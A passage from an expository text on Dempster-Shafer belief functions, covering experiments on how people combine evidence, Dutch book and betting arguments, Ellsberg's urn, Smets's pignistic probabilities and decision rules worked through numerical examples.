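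The students also left much of their belief uncommitted, though less as evidence accumulated. The average mass on the whole frame was 0.53 for single items, 0.32 for pairs and 0.20 for groups of three. When successive items all pointed to the same suspect, 22 of 33 students lowered this mass at each step, and only one consistently gave a figure between those for the separate items. Most of these students therefore did not combine evidence by averaging, which the lamp experiment had suggested was the natural way to combine opinions.

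Conflicting evidence is a harder test. Suppose one item supports suspect D to degree 0.7 and another supports suspect G to degree 0.4. Dempster's rule leaves 0.25 of the support uncommitted, while Yager's rule, which assigns the conflicting support to the whole frame, leaves 0.46. Curley used each student's figures for single items to calculate how much support each rule would leave uncommitted across all the conflicting cases. The average was 0.25 under Dempster's rule and 0.44 under Yager's, and the students left an average of 0.27.

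Individual responses varied widely despite that close match. About two thirds of the 524 responses fell outside the range between the two rules' values, with 219 below Dempster's and 127 above Yager's. Only 25 of the 66 students had a consistent pattern. Of these, 17 kept committing belief to the implicated suspects, much as Dempster's rule does, and 8 withdrew belief when the evidence conflicted. The results therefore support Dempster's rule as a description of the group's average response, but not of how most of the students responded.

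Curley's response form told students that their numbers had to add up to one. This rules out the totals above one that people produce when they judge each suspect separately. Asking students to divide 100 percentage points would do the same. The absence of such totals therefore isn't evidence that masses are easier to judge than probabilities.

### Neither descriptive nor normative

Tversky was looking for rules that might describe untrained reasoning better than probability does, and he and Krantz took an interest in Shafer's book. In the late 1970s Tversky asked whether its rules were meant to describe how people reason or to prescribe how they should. Shafer answered that they did neither. His theory could not account for the biases that Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had identified, and he regarded neither it nor the Bayesian theory as a norm.

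Krantz and Tversky thought this answer needed more depth. Tversky later suggested a third category, prescriptive models, judged by whether they help people make better decisions. Shafer preferred to call a belief-function analysis simply a legitimate argument. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa also used the word "prescriptive", but meant only that an adviser should be realistic about how close a client can come to the Bayesian ideal. His collaborator John Pratt wrote in 1986 that it is "a waste of time" to look for other kinds of rationality in judgements that depart from that ideal.

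Pratt's position is consistent with all the experiments. If people give three rival candidates a total of 126 per cent, a Bayesian can treat the excess as an error. But Shafer can defend his theory in the same way, since the conjunction fallacy is also an error under his rules. Experiments on how people judge evidence therefore can't settle which calculus they ought to use.

A Bayesian who asks for the probability of each of several hypotheses separately will probably get a total above one, and rescaling the total to one assumes that every estimate was too high by the same proportion. Asking about two hypotheses at a time avoids the excess, although Windschitl's results suggest that the two estimates may add up to one partly because of the response scale. Totals are less of a concern when eliciting masses for belief functions. The greater concern there is that two careful people will assign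 the same alibi masses as different as 0.20 and 0.84.

An experimenter could test which method's questions lead people to better conclusions by training separate groups in the two methods, giving them the same cases and comparing their conclusions with the truth. Curley's experiment did not allow this comparison, because the students stated only masses and the murder case they judged was fictional.

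## Betting, coherence and decisions

Experiments can show that people's numbers don't add up, but not whether they should. For that, Bayesians usually turn to betting. Their best-known argument, which Bruno de Finetti made popular, concerns a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It has four premises:

1. The strength of a person's belief in A is the price they put on a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise.
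2. They will buy or sell the ticket at that price.
3. If they are willing to make each of several bets, they are willing to make them all together.
4. It is irrational to have prices that let an opponent win whatever happens.

The smudged note about the theft gave a degree of belief of 0.3 in Ann's guilt and 0.2 in her innocence. Someone who uses these numbers as prices will sell a ticket on her guilt for 0.3 and a ticket on her innocence for 0.2. They take in 0.5 but must pay out 1, because one of the tickets has to win. If the prices were 0.7 and 0.5, an opponent would sell them both tickets for 1.2, and they would get back only 1. Only prices that sum to 1 avoid both losses.

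The same reasoning applies to claims that don't exhaust the possibilities. Suppose somebody prices "Bob did it" at 0.1, "Cal did it" at 0.1 and "Bob or Cal did it" at 0.3. An opponent can sell them the third ticket for 0.3 and buy the other two from them for 0.2 in total. The payouts cancel whoever did it, so the opponent keeps 0.1.

De Finetti also had a version of the argument without an opponent. Each number a person states receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If someone states 0.3 for Ann's guilt and 0.2 for her innocence, the total penalty is 0.53 if she is guilty and 0.73 if she isn't. Stating 0.55 and 0.45 reduces these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. Dennis Lindley extended this result in 1982 to many other ways of scoring.

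The penalty makes sense for forecasts, which should be as close to the truth as possible. But 0.3 is the probability that the note proves Ann's guilt, and that number should be low if the note is weak evidence, even if she is guilty. So this version shows that degrees of belief make poor forecasts, and Shafer could accept that.

### One price or two

Shafer rejects the second premise of the betting argument, that a person must name a single price at which he would both buy and sell a bet. Shafer says he might want a gap between the two prices, refuse to gamble at all, or gamble only with people who know no more than he does. The early writers on probability had a reason for a single price, because they were discussing fair games, in which buyer and seller both break even in the long run. De Finetti wanted to do without long-run frequencies, so he replaced fair prices with personal ones but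 kept the single-price requirement. Shafer says he has never seen a justification for that requirement.

The best reply on de Finetti's behalf is that people often can't refuse to bet. Someone who has to take one side of a bet at every possible price will switch from buying to selling at some price, and that is their single price. The argument is therefore strongest for forced choices, and it doesn't show that a person must hold additive beliefs when nothing forces them to bet.

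In *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, Kerkvliet and Meester (2017) examine what follows without the second premise. They define a person's degree of belief in A as the highest price that person would pay for a ticket on A. The person must accept any bet that is certain to win, accept a bet at any stake if they accept it at one, and accept two bets together if they accept each. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that such a person can never face a sure loss, and that the prices are additive only if the buying price equals the selling price for every claim. They admit that the condition on stakes suits only idealised people, since someone happy to risk one euro may not want to risk a million.

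A ticket on Ann's guilt pays 1 if she is guilty, and a ticket on her innocence pays 1 if she is innocent. Selling the guilt ticket for 0.8 has the same result as buying the innocence ticket for 0.2. Someone who pays at most 0.3 for the guilt ticket and at most 0.2 for the innocence ticket will therefore sell the guilt ticket for 0.8 or more. Their degree of belief in her guilt is 0.3, and its plausibility is 0.8. Under the vacuous belief function, a person buys only at 0 and sells only at 1, so in effect they don't bet. Kerkvliet and Meester consider this reasonable for a man who claims to be a child's father before anyone has done a DNA test.

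The lower probabilities of Peter Williams and Peter Walley are prices of this kind. Such prices don't always form a belief function, even when they rule out a sure loss, as the two linked coin tosses showed. Kerkvliet and Meester need a further condition to get exactly the belief functions.

Shafer objects instead that betting prices leave out a person's reasons for them, so they offer nothing to compare the actual evidence with, and that they include no rule for combining evidence.

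### Bets that may never be settled

Belief functions can also come from bets with a single price, if the tickets pay only when a claim is proved. Suppose people may never learn whether Ann took the money. A ticket on her guilt pays 1 if it becomes known that she did, and a ticket on her innocence pays 1 if it becomes known that she didn't. Someone who sells both tickets, for 0.3 and 0.2, no longer faces a sure loss, because they keep the 0.5 if neither becomes known.

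The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray showed in 1989 that if people will eventually learn only that the truth lies in some set of possibilities, coherent prices for bets must form a belief function. Which set they will learn is an ordinary uncertain question, so the usual Dutch book argument applies and the sets must have additive probabilities, which are the masses. A ticket on A pays if the final set lies inside A, so its price is the total mass of such sets, which is Bel(A). *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* has a similar theorem.

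This seems to me the neatest betting argument for belief functions, but it covers few decisions, because the results of most decisions don't depend on what is proved. For example, an engineer who replaces the faulty component has a working circuit even if nobody proves which part was at fault.

### Expected payoffs as a range

A Bayesian chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A mass function usually gives only a range of expected payoffs. Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, illustrates this with a carnival wheel that has ten equal sectors. Four show $1, two show $5, two show $10, one shows $20, and the last has a hidden amount, which must be one of these four. A spin costs $6.

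The visible sectors contribute 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = $5.40. The hidden sector has mass 0.1 on the whole set of amounts, so it adds between $0.10 and $2.00. The expected payoff is between $5.50 and $7.40. In general, the lower expected payoff is the sum of each mass times the worst payoff in its focal set, and the upper one uses the best payoffs instead.

If the spin cost $5, it would be worth buying whatever the hidden sector showed, but at $6 the range of expected values doesn't determine whether to buy it. Treating the four amounts as equally likely gives an expected value of $6.30, while assuming that the hidden sector resembles the visible ones gives exactly $6.00.

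Strat instead asks for one more number, the probability r that the hidden sector has the best possible payoff for the player rather than the worst. The expected payoff is then 5.50 + 1.90r, so the spin is worth $6 if r is above about 0.26. Since the carnival operator probably chose what to hide, Strat would set r at 0 and pay no more than $5.50. He proves that the same interpolation works for any mass function over payoffs. In *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* (1990), he stresses that r is an assumption made in order to choose, and should be kept separate from the evidence.

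### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people make and that no probabilities can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People first choose between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

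Most people prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. If they were maximising expected payoff, the first preference would mean that red is more probable than black. The second would mean that black is more probable than red, because both bets in the second choice win on yellow.

The mass function for the draw puts 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}.

| Winning colours | Degree of belief | Plausibility | Lower expected payoff | Upper expected payoff |
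|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33 | $33 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | $0 | $67 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | $33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | $67 | $67 |

Someone who ranks bets by degree of belief, or by lower expected payoff, makes the common choices, but the mass function alone doesn't require ranking them this way. Someone who ranks them by upper expected payoff makes the opposite choices, black and then "red or yellow".

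Bayesians generally regard the common choices as a mistake. Savage's axioms include the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any outcome that pays the same whichever option they choose. A yellow ball pays nothing under both of the first two bets and $100 under both of the others. If yellow is ignored, both choices are between winning on red and winning on black, so people should pick the same color both times.

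The mistake can cost money. Suppose someone holds a ticket on black and a ticket on "red or yellow" for the same draw. Together the tickets pay exactly $100 whatever the colour. The holder pays $1 to swap the first for a ticket on red, then $1 to swap the second for a ticket on "black or yellow". The new pair also pays exactly $100, so the holder has spent $2 without changing the payoff.

This happens only if the holder judges each ticket on its own. Someone who compares whole holdings by their lower expected payoff values both pairs at $100 and refuses to pay for the swaps. But they have to consider everything else they hold when judging a bet. Additive probabilities have a practical advantage here, since a Bayesian can judge each bet separately, at least for small sums.

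A Bayesian can also defend the common choices when the people making them suspect that the organiser fills the urn after deciding which bets to offer. Black may then be less probable when the bet is on black, just as the hidden sector of the wheel is probably a bad one.

### Smets's two levels

Smets agreed with the Bayesians that people who are forced to bet need additive probabilities, but he didn't think their beliefs had to be additive too. In his transferable belief model, a person represents and combines evidence with belief functions, and converts the result to probabilities only when making a decision. The conversion divides the mass assigned to each set equally among the set's members. Smets called the results pignistic probabilities, from the Latin *pignus*, a stake or wager.

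For the theft note, Ann gets her own 0.3, half of the 0.1 on {Ann, Bob} and a third of the 0.4 on the whole frame:

Ann: 0.3 + 0.1/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.483
Bob: 0.2/2 + 0.1/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.283
Cal: 0.2/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.233

Denœux (2018), in the review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes a further argument Smets gave for this formula. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two mass functions applies. Converting each one to probabilities and averaging the results should give the same answer as averaging the mass functions first and then converting. Smets showed that equal division is the only method that meets this requirement.

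With equal division, the probabilities again depend on how we list the possibilities. If the investigator splits Cal into "Cal, by the door" and "Cal, by the window", the 0.2 on {Bob, Cal} now covers three possibilities and the 0.4 covers four.

| Suspect | Three possibilities | Cal split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.483 | 0.450 |
| Bob | 0.283 | 0.217 |
| Cal | 0.233 | 0.333 |

Cal has overtaken Bob although nobody has learned anything. Smets's answer was that a person should settle on a list before betting, but Denœux notes that there isn't always a clear basis for choosing one. He also cites a proof by Nic Wilson that varying the list can move the expected payoff across the whole range from the lower to the upper value. Ann's pignistic probability, for instance, could be almost anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The choice of list therefore has much the same effect as Strat's r, even though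 the method appears to need no extra assumption.

Smets's model can also expose a bettor to a sure loss when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ann's investigator is about to learn whether Bob did it. If Bob didn't, the masses are the same as when he turned out to have been abroad, and Ann's pignistic probability becomes 0.4 + 0.4/2 = 0.6. But the probabilities before the news imply a price of 0.483/0.717, or 0.674, for a ticket on Ann that is refunded if the thief was Bob. An opponent can sell the investigator this ticket at 0.674 and buy it back at 0.6 if Bob is cleared. By adding a small side bet on Bob, the opponent gains 0.053 whoever did it.

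Smets maintained that his model avoids Dutch books. Denœux reports that Snow questioned this in print and that Smets's rebuttal was never published. The example suggests that the model protects a person who places all their bets at once, but not one who must also quote prices for bets that depend on later news.

Smets's model also fails to explain the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. It assigns red, black and yellow a betting probability of 1/3 each, so a person who follows it should be indifferent between the bets in both pairs.

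Shafer rejected the conversion. He wrote that we shouldn't pretend to have knowledge we lack "simply to make our decision making look tidier".

### Other rules for choosing

Denœux compares the main decision rules using an example with four stocks and three economic scenarios. The mass is 0.4 on scenario 1, 0.2 on the set of scenarios 1 and 2, 0.1 on scenario 3 and 0.3 on the set of all three.

| Stock | Payoffs in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | Lower expected payoff | Upper expected payoff | Expected payoff with Smets's probabilities |
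|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37, 25, 23 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 49, 70, 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
| 3 | 4, 96, 1 | 2.8 | 49.7 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 22, 76, 25 | 22.3 | 49.3 | 33.4 |

Stock 2 is best in all three columns, but without the evidence the rules disagree. An investor with a vacuous belief function would buy stock 1 if they compared the worst payoffs, stock 3 if they compared the best, and stock 4 if they compared the averages. They would buy stock 2 if they minimised their greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between their payoff and the best one available in the same scenario.

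The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that, under a few conditions, a choice made in complete ignorance can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. One condition is that splitting a scenario into two with identical payoffs shouldn't change the decision. This rules out averaging. In Denœux's example, an investor who averages payoffs switches from stock 4 to stock 2 on noticing that scenario 1 could occur with or without life on Mars. Another condition is that adding a new option shouldn't change how the old ones compare, which rules out minimising regret.

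Jaffray extended this reasoning to belief functions. He applied the standard axioms for expected utility to mass functions over outcomes, and added that one set of outcomes should be at least as good as another if its worst and best members are each at least as good as the other's. Someone who satisfies these axioms values each focal set by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, then averages these values using the masses as weights. The weights on the worst and best outcomes can differ from one set to another. If they are the same for every set, the result is Strat's rule.

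We can find the weight by asking someone to compare two offers. One pays between $0 and $100, with nothing else known, and the other pays $0 with probability w and $100 otherwise. The w at which they are indifferent measures their pessimism. With Ellsberg's urn, anyone whose w is above 1/2 makes the common choices. So Jaffray's theory can accommodate these choices, but the belief function explains them only together with a separate fact about the person's attitude to the unknown.

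Other rules allow a person to say that the evidence doesn't settle the choice. Walley proposed discarding an option only if some other option has a higher expected payoff under every probability distribution that fits the masses. This rule eliminates stocks 3 and 4 but leaves stock 1, because a distribution with 0.6 on scenario 1 and 0.4 on scenario 3 gives stock 1 an expected payoff of 31.4 and stock 2 an expected payoff of 30.2. With Ellsberg's urn, the rule eliminates none of the bets. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) also values options by intervals instead of single numbers.

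Shafer's own proposal, which he wrote in 1982 but published only in 2016, does not use utilities. He argued that people construct their goals, as they construct their degrees of belief, and that goals are never infinitely detailed. A person lists their goals and gives each a weight. For each goal, an action scores the goal's weight multiplied by the sum of the degree of belief and the plausibility that the action achieves it. If the only goal is to win Ellsberg's $100, red and black each score 2/3 and the other two bets each score 4/3. Shafer's rule therefore leaves a person indifferent within each pair of bets, as Smets's does.

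### Odds that nobody can beat

Shafer later found a way to connect belief functions with betting that doesn't require anyone to offer bets. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* takes the idea from the French mathematician Jean Ville. In this view, holding a probability means judging that nobody who bets at the corresponding odds will multiply the money they risk by a large factor. Shafer considers this safer than de Finetti's version, in which a person offers bets to everyone, including people who know more.

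Suppose we say that witnesses like Betty are reliable with probability 0.9, and a sceptic with $1 thinks the true figure is 0.5. At our odds, the sceptic can bet so that their money is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 after each reliable witness and by 0.5/0.1 after each unreliable one. If five of the next ten witnesses are unreliable, the sceptic ends up with about $165, which is strong evidence against our 0.9. If only one is unreliable, they end up with about 3 cents. The sceptic's final capital in dollars is the likelihood ratio for 0.5 against 0.9, so the betting test measures evidence as a Bayesian would when comparing these two figures.

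When Betty says that a tree has fallen on the car, Shafer keeps the 0.9 probability that she is reliable because he judges that her statement doesn't help a sceptic beat those odds. Dempster's rule follows from similar judgements about several items of evidence. Dora is reliable with probability 0.8 and Ed with probability 0.5. For $0.40 we can buy half a ticket on Dora's reliability, which pays $0.50 if she is reliable, and then use the $0.50 to buy a full ticket on Ed's. This turns $0.40 into $1 if both are reliable, so the probability that both are reliable is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second purchase makes sense only if learning whether Dora is reliable doesn't help anyone beat the odds on Ed.

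Under this interpretation, someone using a belief function must first judge that the new evidence would not help a sceptic profit by betting at the original probabilities. Fred's report of ice in July fails this test because it raises the probability that he was careless to about 0.93. A sceptic who could still pay 0.2 for tickets worth 1 if Fred was careless would soon be rich. In January, when ice is common, his report might give a sceptic no such advantage.

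Because the interpretation concerns the long run, Shafer applies it to a single forecast only by imagining that forecast in a sequence of similar ones. Such a sequence is easy to imagine for Betty's reliability, and records of past witnesses could supply one. It is much harder to imagine one for the stubs of rafters in Shafer's attic, since he would need a record of how often his theories about old houses had turned out to be sound.
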